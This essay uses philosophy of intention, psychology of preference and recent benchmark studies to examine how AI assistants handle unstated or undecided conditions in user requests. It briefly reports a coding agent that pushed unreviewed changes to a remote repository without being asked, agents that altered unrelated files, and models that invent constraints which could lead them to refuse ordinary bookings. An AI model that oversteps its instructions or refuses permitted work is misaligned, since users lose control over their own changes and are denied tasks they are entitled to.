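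In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, first published in the 1830s, the jurist Francis Lieber describes a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat." Lieber lists eight things the servant understands without being told. For example, the money is for the meat, not a present, and the servant should go to the usual butcher and bring back the change. If he keeps the change, the housekeeper will say that she meant him to return it. The list also includes not adding anything disagreeable to the meat on the way home, but it sounds odder to say that she intended that.

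John Searle illustrates background assumptions with a restaurant order. The customer orders a hamburger in *Literal meaning* (1978) and a steak with fried potatoes in a later version, which Recanati (2002) quotes in *The limits of expressibility*. Searle takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the steak to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. A steak encased in concrete would not fill the order, even though Searle had no reason to think about concrete when he placed it.

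One answer is that these speakers did intend the conditions, because people can intend things they aren't thinking about. Searle's own answer is that the conditions depend on practical know-how, which doesn't consist of intentions. The conditions could instead be social norms, which bind whoever carries out a request.

### Intending something without thinking of it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that people believe many things they aren't thinking about, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Presumably they can intend things in the same way. The user intends to go home after the dinner, even while thinking only about the menu.

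The usual evidence for such an intention is what the person would have said. Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 1004 after 1000. The teacher protests that he already meant the pupil to write 1002. Wittgenstein accepts this if it means the teacher would have answered "1002" if anyone had asked. But he compares the teacher's claim to a man's claim that he would have jumped into the water if somebody else had fallen in. The man's claim may well be true, but while everyone was on the bank, he didn't intend to jump in.

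Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) makes the relevant distinction for beliefs. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. For thirty years, the user has had a dispositional belief that the sister can't eat nuts. The user probably had only a disposition to believe that the restaurant's piano weighs more than its menu.

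The same distinction applies to intentions. The user already intends the meal to be safe for the sister, even while thinking about something else, but was only disposed to form an intention about distance. In the dice example, a parent who decided last year to keep the children away from gambling already intended to exclude dice but didn't say so. A parent who had never considered gambling was ready to exclude it but hadn't yet formed the intention. Both parents would make the same complaint, so we can't tell from the complaint whether the intention already existed.

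A user's unstated condition that a restaurant be nearby is at most a weak sort of intention. Someone could object that this distinguishes intentions from background assumptions too sharply. Some philosophers hold that believing something just is having suitable dispositions, such as to say it, to rely on it and to be surprised if it turns out false. If intending is similar, a user who would reject a distant restaurant already intends a near one, and also intends the restaurant not to be on the moon or inside a lion's cage. That is harmless if an intention is only a disposition to object, but on Bratman's account intentions both rule out options and make people look for means. The condition about distance rules out options, since a user looking through restaurants would skip the distant ones without noticing, but it doesn't make the user look for means, because the user takes no steps to keep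 the restaurant close.

### Searle's Background

Searle says that an intention has conditions of satisfaction, which are the circumstances in which it counts as carried out. He thinks it has these conditions only because the person has a "Background" of abilities and practices that are not intentions or beliefs. A diner knows how to order a meal much as he knows how to walk, without consulting a list of facts about waiters. Searle separates the Background from the "Network", which contains the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions. The nut allergy belongs to the Network because the user has a belief about it, while the condition about distance seems to belong to the Background.

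Searle supports this with the word "cut". Someone told to "cut the grass" who stabs the lawn with a knife has not obeyed, and neither has someone told to "cut the cake" who runs over it with a lawnmower. Searle says that "cut" is not ambiguous and that both orders use it literally. The difference in what counts as obeying comes from what people know about lawns and cakes. If a business sold grass in strips to customers who wanted a lawn in a hurry, its workers could obey "cut the grass" by slicing it, even though the words would still have the same meaning.

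Explaining this by adding more intentions also risks a regress. If the speaker needed a second intention to settle how the helper should take "cut", that intention would be open to misunderstanding too, and would need a third. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about rules, saying that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He and Searle stop the regress at something people can simply do because of their training and habits.

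Recanati agrees with Searle that a sentence such as "cut the grass" keeps its meaning while what counts as obeying it varies, but he rejects Searle's extension of this claim to orders and intentions. An order to mow the grass and an order to slice it are different orders, even if the speaker uses the same words for both, because changing what would satisfy an order changes its content. Recanati writes that the place where the diner wants the meal is "clearly part of what is meant".

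This is a good objection to treating intentions like sentences, but Searle can accept much of it, since he also says that an intention would not be the intention it is without the Background. The remaining disagreement is whether a condition that helps determine what a person intends is also part of the intention's content. For example, a person can intend to play chess without separately intending that bishops move diagonally, but a game in which bishops moved like knights would not be what the person intended. Likewise, a booking two hundred miles away doesn't carry out the user's intention, whether or not the user had an intention about distance.

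### A norm for whoever carries out the request

Wittgenstein says the words "Let's play a game of chess" are connected to all the rules of chess by the list of rules, the way people teach the game and the day-to-day practice of playing it. If unstated conditions work like this, they come from shared customs, and a helper has to respect them whatever the speaker had in mind.

Lieber's errand fits this account well. He says the servant understands the order through "common sense and good faith". The servant owes the housekeeper good faith, so the condition about the change doesn't depend on her having thought of it. The law has a similar duty, which *The Letter and the Spirit* (Barnett and Bernick, 2018) applies to judges who interpret a constitution. The paper takes the duty from contract law, where courts also use default rules to fill gaps, and from the law on trustees and others who must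 act in someone else's interest. In both fields, the duty stops people from exploiting the discretion that others have given them. A servant who kept the change because nobody had told him to return it would be exploiting his discretion in this way.

The norm account and the dispositional account give different results when a speaker reacts unusually. Suppose the parent finds the children gambling, laughs and joins in. The helper broke no condition according to the dispositional account, but according to the norm account the helper shouldn't have taught somebody else's children to gamble without checking, and was lucky that the parent didn't mind. Now suppose the parent secretly hates chess and is furious to find the children playing it. The helper has broken a condition according to the dispositional account but not according to the norm account, because nobody could have expected the helper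 to know.

Both verdicts about the chess game seem right. The parent didn't get what they wanted, and the helper isn't to blame. The dispositional account better explains whether a result suits the person who asked for it, and the norm account better explains what a helper should have done with the information available.

Norms can't be the whole explanation, though, because the speaker can usually set them aside. A parent who says "teach them poker" has released the helper from the rule against gambling. Norms also don't specify which butcher this family uses or which cuts it puts in its soup, and the servant has to know both. Custom may require him to follow the household's habits, but he can learn them only from that household.

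### Why nobody can list the conditions in advance

Lieber thought that speakers would make this problem worse by stating their conditions. If the housekeeper had listed all eight of hers, he wrote, each would have needed further specification. She would have had to explain what to do if the usual butcher was shut, and then how far away a convenient stall could be.

Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down an ordinary conversation and, beside it, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. Whenever he asked for more precision, their explanations created more to explain, and they eventually gave up and complained that the task was impossible. Garfinkel concluded that agreements come with an unspoken "et cetera" clause, by which the parties treat unforeseen events as if their agreement had covered them all along.

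The clause may explain why the parent says "I didn't mean that sort of game" rather than "I'd like to add a rule about dice". If people routinely talk about new conditions as if they were old ones, the past tense in such complaints is poor evidence that they had the intention earlier.

The computer scientist John McCarthy encountered the same difficulty when he tried to express common sense in logic, and called it the qualification problem. Suppose a program has to work out that some people can cross a river in a rowing boat. It needs a rule about when boats work, but the boat must not leak, the oars must be there, the oars must not be broken, and so on without end. His solution, which he called circumscription, has the program assume that nothing is wrong unless its information implies otherwise. In a later version, the rule looks like this:

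boat(x) ∧ ¬abnormal(x) → can-cross(x)

The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow, so it can conclude that the boat will cross without checking every possible fault. If it learns that the boat leaks, and it has a rule that leaking boats are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. The program can therefore act without a complete list of possible faults, as long as it can recognise that a leak matters when it finds one.

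Recanati distinguishes the claim that a speaker can make any one assumption explicit from the claim that a speaker can make all of them explicit at once. Only the first is compatible with Searle's examples, because each new statement relies on further assumptions. So a user can always add "within ten miles" to a request, but can't write one that leaves nothing to the assistant's common sense.

### How an assumption differs from an undecided detail

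*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a developer's account of asking a coding agent for a couple of small changes. When the agent finished, it immediately pushed them to the remote copy of the code. "I never told it to push," the developer writes, adding that they hadn't reviewed the changes yet. The developer didn't have to weigh the arguments for pushing before objecting.

The user who hasn't decided on the surprise would have to think about it and could reasonably decide either way. A question about a background assumption has only one likely answer, so an assistant that asked "Should the restaurant be in this part of the country?" would learn nothing and look foolish.

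A quick objection doesn't prove that a detail was a background assumption. The user would object just as quickly to a dish full of nuts, although the allergy is an unsaid detail. A background assumption can also become an undecided detail. If the sister turns out to be at a wedding two hundred miles away that weekend, the user has a reason to consider a restaurant there and may have to think about it.

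It is sometimes unclear whether a condition is part of a task. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked code written by AI agents against each task's requirements, including unstated ones that followed from the task and the software's documentation. One task was to let people save data to a file of their choice, and the instructions didn't mention file names containing a colon. The reference solution could handle such names, but many agents' solutions could not. The researchers blamed the instructions, not the agents, for this. They still found that 34.4% of the 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests broke some requirement. That figure combines stated and unstated requirements, so it doesn't show how often agents miss the unstated ones.

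### How often language models meet unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. One requirement for travel advice was to include warnings about the weather. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, and used scripts and language models to check whether the answers met all 20.

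A model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. The researchers think developers have trained models to meet these requirements because they are so widely useful. The share was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in some situations, such as the weather warnings. Searle's and Lieber's conditions are often of this kind, because they matter only when something unusual happens.

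However, many of the requirements in this study are not background assumptions. The researchers kept a requirement if just one of three people thought it important, and some, such as opening an answer with a summary, may not matter to a user. The study is better evidence about models' default behaviour than about whether they respect conditions nearly everyone would insist on.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with unstated conditions that two reviewers agreed users would expect. In one task, the user wants to share a podcast with a colleague, with one earbud each, and the agent has to combine the left and right channels so that both hear everything. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every condition in 48.3% of the tasks. Models that met only some of a task's conditions often hadn't looked for available information,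 such as a calendar entry. Everyday failure rates are probably lower, because the researchers discarded any task that all the leading models passed and the agents couldn't ask questions.

A model can also assume a condition that doesn't apply. In February 2026, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) compares this to the frame problem, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's puzzle about how a program can determine which facts an action leaves unchanged. The paper reports that prompting one model to reason in steps raised its success rate from 0% to 85%.

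But a model may answer "drive" simply because driving is the safer answer, without taking the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested for this with pairs of questions that differ in one fact. If the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is fine. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the option that the hidden condition would require, across 100 such pairs.

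| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

All ten models added nonexistent conditions more often than they missed real ones. An assistant with this tendency might refuse to book a restaurant across town because it assumed the guests couldn't travel. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. On four of the models, they also tried three prompts meant to improve reasoning, and only one of the twelve combinations helped.

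### What happens when the model changes

A model that follows an unstated assumption today may not do so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements were met over 20% less often after an update, almost twice the share for stated requirements. GPT-4o's answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the versions released in May and August 2024.

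Later models have changed in similar ways. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) looked at whether Claude models preserve doctests, small examples in a program's documentation that also serve as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 44.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 33.7%. The researchers used GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, among other models, to select the tasks, which may have affected this comparison.

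*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents altered unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. The same model behaved very differently in different agent programs, so a user can't tell from the model alone what an agent will leave untouched.

Stating a requirement usually helps. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses that passed the content checks rose from 50.79% to 94.40% once the prompt described the required content. But models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. They recommend tracking all important requirements but stating only those that the current model tends to miss. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes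 Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a small study of what happens when requirements change, found no consistent benefit from more explicit specifications. Changes broke working features in 4 of 24 programs written from the most complete specifications and in 2 of 24 written from each of the other types, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Running a model several times and comparing its answers can fail to reveal missing requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on short programming problems with information left out. Depending on the model and the set of problems, the ten programs generated for a problem all behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of cases. A developer who saw ten matching programs would have no sign that the model had chosen between several readings of the request.

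## Whether filling an undecided detail can be called inferring intent

When an assistant fills a gap in a user's plan on its own, engineers usually say that it has inferred the user's intent. The objection to this phrase is that there must be a fact to infer. An assistant that infers a rule against nuts is right, because the user made that rule thirty years ago. But on Wednesday the user hasn't decided whether the dinner should be a surprise. The user intends neither to have a surprise nor to avoid one, so an assistant that infers either intention is mistaken, however good its evidence.

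Bayesian goal inference can hide this mistake. An assistant might list "surprise" and "no surprise" as the possible goals and give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These must add up to 1, so the calculation excludes a user who has neither goal. If a designer adds "undecided" to the list, good evidence may lead the assistant to infer correctly that the user is undecided, which is an inference about intent but doesn't determine the undecided detail.

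Anyone who calls filling an undecided detail "inferring intent" has to say what fact the assistant infers when it picks one option. That fact might be something already in the user's mind, the choice the user will make later, or the range of outcomes the user would accept.

### Something already in the user's mind

An assistant can infer a lot about the user's present state of mind. For example, the user may hate lying to the sister and may have loved a friend's surprise party. Neither of these is a decision, but together they may amount to a latent preference, one the user has but can't yet state, and then there is a fact to infer. But if the user will form a preference only by thinking the question over, it will be a constructed preference, which doesn't yet exist on Wednesday for the assistant to infer.

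Psychologists have argued about whether people usually already have a preference when they are asked about it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best, because people often form a preference while answering a question about it.

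His main evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Someone with a settled ranking should rank the bets the same way both times. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it far enough, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

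The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding and tested it against 13 possible objections. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to shift people's valuations of goods with unrelated numbers. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom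 fifth.

The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so to rule this out, the researchers played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing more of it. The average was about 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second, although everyone had just heard the noise and knew how annoying it was.

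Later work weakens the case for the social security result. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, report that studies of this kind have had inconsistent results. In one of them, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect. A meta-analysis of 53 studies, on which Maniadis also worked, found a moderate effect on the prices people would pay or accept, smaller than in the early studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis covering judgments of all sorts, found a large effect overall, but a reduced or even absent one when the starting number was random or people had incentives to answer well. Incentives made no discernible difference in the 53 studies, but both meta-analyses found that random numbers have less influence than others, and a social security number is effectively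 random. The casino result is therefore better evidence for constructed preferences than the keyboard result.

Even the keyboard experiment contains some evidence of stable preferences. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Simonson argues that much of the evidence that preferences are constructed reflects the difficulty of judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads people to rely on whatever comparison is available. On this view, the students had preferences but struggled to express them in dollars.

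Simonson thinks that people also have "inherent" preferences, some of which stay dormant until they encounter the right object. His example is his own sudden liking for a pillow. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift agree in *The Synthesis of Preference* that such preferences matter, but would rather call them dispositions. A child who has never eaten chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet things, which becomes a preference for chocolate over broccoli once the child has tasted both.

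Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is currently difficult to test whether a given choice came from a disposition or from the situation. Simonson may have had a dormant liking for that pillow, or something about the shop may have made it attractive without his noticing. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), another reply to Simonson, calls his notion of an inherent preference unclear and argues that constructed preferences can be stable too. Someone who forms a preference afresh each time may keep arriving at the same one.

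Simonson's case is strongest where a person has to compare things on one scale, such as the quality of two wines. The surprise involves a trade-off. If the user likes the idea of seeing the sister's face as the lights come on but dislikes deceiving her for a week, an assistant might infer both feelings correctly and still not know how the user weighs them against each other. The user may not have decided that either.

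### The choice the user will make later

An assistant could instead try to predict what the user will decide, and that prediction can be right or wrong. If the user decides on Friday to tell the sister everything, an assistant that predicted a surprise was wrong.

However, predicting what the user will decide on Friday is different from finding out what the user intends on Wednesday. Someone might see that an undecided friend is going to leave her job, but she doesn't yet intend to leave, and they shouldn't tell her employer that she does. If the assistant acts on its prediction and invites the sister, the user will never make the choice that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

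The choice may also depend on how it comes up. The user might agree to "Shall I keep this a secret from her?" and might equally have agreed to "Shall I send your sister an invitation?" Kivetz and colleagues describe a model by Amos Tversky and Simonson that allows for both a stable preference and an effect of context:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here *V* is how attractive option *x* looks among the set of options *S*, *v* is its value to the person in any context, *g* is the effect of the other options on offer, and θ is the weight of that effect. The model is about sets of options, but a similar calculation works for the wording of a question. Suppose the surprise has a stable value of 6 and an ordinary invitation has 5, and the wording can add up to 2 to either. The wording can then determine which one the person picks. If the sister once walked out of a surprise party in tears, the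 value of a surprise might drop to 1. No wording could then make up the difference, and an assistant could safely predict the answer.

Sometimes a user would make the same choice however the question came up. When the choice would depend on that, an assistant that words the question partly determines the answer it is trying to predict.

### The outcomes the user would accept

The assistant might only be inferring which outcomes would satisfy the user. This describes the case of the restaurant's two tables well, because either table would satisfy the user and the assistant doesn't need to infer anything more.

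Ariely and colleagues suggest that people's valuations work in a similar way. A person might have a range of acceptable prices for an ordinary bottle of wine, say $5 to $30. They would refuse to pay $40 and agree to pay $3, but the range doesn't determine whether they would pay $25. If they agree to pay $25, the decision becomes a precedent, and they will afterwards value a better bottle at more than $25. An observer who saw only the later choices might think the person had known these values all along.

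The user may also find both a surprise party and an ordinary one acceptable. The assistant can infer this correctly and still have no reason to choose one over the other. It also can't choose arbitrarily, as it could with the table, because the user isn't indifferent about whether the party is a surprise. The user's acceptance afterwards is poor evidence of what they intended, because they may cheerfully make the best of it once the sister has her invitation.

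### An assistant that helps users discover what they want

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, accept much of the objection. They complain that developers train assistants to ask clarifying questions as if users always had the answers. In their example, someone asks for a personal essay, dislikes the tone of the draft and can't say what would be better. After reading one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant, the person realises that the essay should be revealing but restrained.

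To train an assistant for such people, the researchers built simulated users who start out unable to say everything they want. They took a finished work, such as a story, and had a language model list the requirements the work met. The model generalized these in several steps and arranged the results in trees, with the general requirements at the top. One branch might run from "includes an animal" through "includes a pet" to "includes a cat". Each work typically had five or six trees with about 27 requirements, which the researchers call intents. At the start of a conversation, the simulated user has discovered only some of the intents at the top.

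After each reply from the assistant, the simulation updates what the user has discovered:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {i ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, i) = 1}

*Iₜ* is the set of intents discovered so far, and *R(Iₜ)* contains the undiscovered ones directly below them. For each intent in *R(Iₜ)*, φ is 1 if the reply *rₜ* asks about that intent or shows the user something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. A user who has discovered "pet" will discover "cat" if the assistant writes about a cat or suggests one. A user who has only discovered "animal" has to discover "pet" before "cat".

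Near misses, which are options related to an intent, also help the user discover it. Each intent has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each related option the assistant offers counts 0.25 toward it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A reply that offers a dog and a rabbit scores 0.5, which is too little but lowers the threshold to 0.1. A hamster in the next reply is then enough to make the intent "emerging", so the user can hint at it. The threshold then returns to 0.6, and more near misses can turn the emerging intent into a discovered one.

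The assistant earns a point for every intent the user discovers and loses up to a point for a long reply. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. They compared the trained Llama with the original, the original instructed to help users explore, and CollabLLM, a version that other researchers had trained to ask follow-up questions. The table gives the percentage of intents discovered, excluding those that all or none of the models uncovered.

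| Assistant | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama with instructions | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |

The instructions made Llama worse because it responded mostly by asking clarifying questions. Simulated users can state only what they have discovered, so a user who hasn't yet discovered "cat" gives a vague answer to "What type of pet?" Qwen responded to the same instructions by offering concrete options, and its score on stories rose from 35.2 to 39.0, then to 45.2 with training. The most successful version of Qwen alternated between offering several options and developing one of them, whereas the original nearly always kept revising a single draft. Even so, every model's final work met fewer than 40% of the most specific requirements.

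Clarifying questions fail in this test partly because the rules stop simulated users from answering them, so the test can't measure how often real users are unable to answer. DiscoverLLM also did better than the baselines with CollabLLM's own simulated users, who know what they want from the start, so the training doesn't seem to have made it worse at inferring details that users have decided but not stated.

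Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants. Among those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen and 72% for Qwen with instructions. If the groups were of equal size, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the original Qwen was one person. DiscoverLLM's users also rated their finished writing higher and spent less time on it. Some said the assistant "knew my needs" or had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised". The praise is hard to interpret because a person who has just adopted a good suggestion may feel that they wanted it all along.

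The researchers say that they model the discovery of intents rather than their construction. Their assistant can bring up only possibilities that the simulated user is already disposed towards. They accept that real people may construct their intents entirely during the conversation, which would give an assistant more influence over what they come to want. They also assume that a discovered intent is never dropped. When they checked this against the 75 conversations, they found a real reversal in only four, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". But the task took about 15 minutes on average, whereas someone planning a party has days to change their mind.

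In this framework, the user's tree would already contain either "a surprise" or "no surprise" on Wednesday, and the user would discover which as soon as the assistant mentioned it. The simulation has no state for someone like the user in the example, who can think of both kinds of evening and still hasn't chosen.

### How existing systems treat a gap

Ram and colleagues can't observe what users were thinking, so they classify their 198 systems by the assumption about the gap built into each one's design. They call the three kinds underconstrained, underexpressed and indeterminate. These correspond closely to indifferent, unsaid and undecided details, and the typical response differs for each.

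| Gap | What the design assumes | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Underconstrained | Any reasonable choice will do | Fill in a default that the user can edit |
| Underexpressed | The user has an answer but hasn't conveyed it | Propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct |
| Indeterminate | The user hasn't formed an answer | Generate options for the user to react to |

The word "infer" fits the second row best, because a correction from the user shows that the system was wrong. In the last row, the system had nothing to be wrong about when it produced the options.

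Inferring an intention and helping to form one can look identical on the screen. One system in the review writes four versions of a classroom dialogue, and the instructor picks the one that matches a teaching aim they already had, so the choice is evidence of an earlier intention. Another generates characters, problems and solutions for a designer who has given it very little information, and the designer may be forming an intention by choosing among them. Ram and colleagues call the designer's case "candidate steering" and point out that a different list would have led to a different intent. They also warn that people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. Few systems record who contributed what, so a log of accepted suggestions can make a system seem better at inferring intent than it is.

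Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, and they act on whatever the user conveys. An assistant built this way would treat "maybe we should surprise her" the same as "book a table for twelve". Ram and colleagues suggest that a system could show a preview when an intention is likely but tentative, and go ahead when the user is committed. Their review covers tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, so it isn't direct evidence about booking assistants, where a mistaken booking can cost somebody a deposit.

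### Interpretation and construction

Lawyers distinguish interpretation, which discovers the linguistic meaning of a legal text, from construction, which gives the text legal effect (Lawrence Solum, *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, 2010). Construction may involve little more than applying the meaning when it is clear, but when the text is vague or silent, a judge has to supply something that interpretation can't. Francis Lieber, who wrote about the servant and the soupmeat, drew an early version of the distinction in the 1830s.

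Suppose the user writes "book the Greek place for eight". "Eight" could be the hour or the number of guests, but an assistant that knows twelve people are coming can work out by interpretation that the user means eight o'clock. If the user asks for "a proper fortieth" for their sister, the phrase doesn't settle whether the party should be a surprise. An assistant that sends the sister an invitation gives the request an effect that its meaning didn't determine, which is construction.

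With this vocabulary, nobody has to pretend to have found the answer in the text. A judge who engages in construction has to justify the result by something else, such as a default rule or the purpose of the law. If engineers used the word "construction", they would have to say what justified an assistant's choice about the surprise. The word "inferred" suggests that the user had already made that choice.

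Solum's distinction between interpretation and construction doesn't fit an assistant perfectly. His interpretation concerns the meaning of words, and the nut allergy isn't part of what "book a dinner" means. An assistant that finds the allergy in an old email has made an inference about the user, but it has hardly interpreted the request. The psychologists also use "construction" differently. For Slovic, people construct their own preferences, whereas in law a judge constructs a text that somebody else wrote. If the user thinks about the surprise until Thursday and decides against it, the user has constructed a preference. If the assistant decides on Wednesday, it has constructed the request, and the user may never form the preference. Judges also have authority to fill gaps in the law, which an assistant doesn't acquire merely by doing something similar.

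### What inference can still settle

The best defence of the phrase "inferring intent" is that an assistant must infer a great deal before it can choose sensibly. Even if the user hasn't decided whether to make the evening a surprise, the assistant can infer that the sister must be able to eat the food, that the husband should be in on any secret and that nobody wants her to find out from a restaurant's automatic reminder. These conditions follow from what the user already intends or would insist on, and they rule out most ways of handling the evening.

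The psychology supports this defence, since an assistant could have learned the students' stable rankings even if their dollar figures were arbitrary. An assistant can also infer that a detail is undecided, which keeps it from mistaking its own guess for the user's wish. Inferring limits in this way resembles what the compatibility filter does in the 1988 architecture of Bratman and his colleagues.

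Sometimes the limits leave only one option. If the sister has panic attacks in crowded rooms and the user is determined that she should enjoy herself, the assistant can infer that the user's plan rules out a surprise, even if the user has never connected the two facts. The user hasn't formed an intention about the surprise itself, but their intention that she enjoy herself already excludes it.

If she would enjoy either kind of evening, the same evidence leaves both open. The assistant may have inferred every limit correctly and have a good idea of which way the user is leaning, but sending the invitation would still be making a decision. "Inferring intent" would describe only what it did before that.

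## When an assistant should raise an undecided choice

If an undecided choice is the user's to make, the assistant has to leave it open or raise it. Raising it burdens the user, who may be busy, may not know the answer, or may have wanted help precisely to avoid such questions. Most research on when to ask weighs that burden against the harm of a mistake.

The standard analysis comes from work on mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used the email's text to estimate how likely the user was to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for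 the user to correct.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz's rule is to take whichever option has the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user has a certain goal, and let *u* be the value of each outcome:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

Acting and waiting have the same expected value at some threshold probability that the user has the goal, and acting is better above it. An equation of the same form gives the expected value of asking. Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user has the goal, and much better if the user doesn't. The program therefore waits below a lower threshold, asks between that and a higher one, and acts above the higher one.

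The rule needs one change to fit the dinner, because the user certainly wants a table and the assistant is unsure which restaurant is right. Suppose the right booking is worth 10, having no booking is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 2. If the user can always answer, asking is worth 10 − 2 = 8, however unsure the assistant is.

Booking without asking is worth 10p minus the expected loss from a mistake. If a wrong booking loses 20, perhaps because of a deposit, this is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 8 only when p is above about 93%. If a wrong booking loses 2, the threshold is about 83%. Making the loss ten times smaller lowers the threshold by only ten percentage points, because a reliable answer is worth asking for in both cases.

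Suppose the user can answer only 20% of the time, and otherwise leaves the assistant with its original guess. If the assistant is 60% confident and a wrong booking loses only 2, booking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2. Asking is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.2 − 2 = 4.16. The assistant should therefore book without asking, though it should ask a user who always knows the answer.

| Cost of a wrong booking | Book at 60% confidence | Ask a user who always answers | Ask a user who answers 20% of the time |
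|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 8 | 4.16 |

In the top row, the assistant's best option if it gets no answer is to book nothing, so asking is no better than waiting. In the bottom row, asking is worthwhile only if the user can answer more than about 42% of the time.

This reversal assumes that asking achieves nothing if the user doesn't give an answer. That is reasonable when the user shrugs at a choice between two restaurants. But if the assistant asks about the surprise and the user replies "let me think", the assistant has learned that the user cares and hasn't decided. It now has a good reason not to act on its guess, and the user has started to think about something they might have overlooked.

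The calculation also needs a right answer for *p* to be the probability of, and on Wednesday there is none about the surprise.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) allows for another benefit of asking, which is gaining authorization. It states that a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. An assistant that is 95% sure the user will choose a surprise learns little from a "yes", but it gains permission to act on that belief. Horvitz's equations could include this benefit only if someone assigned a value to permission.

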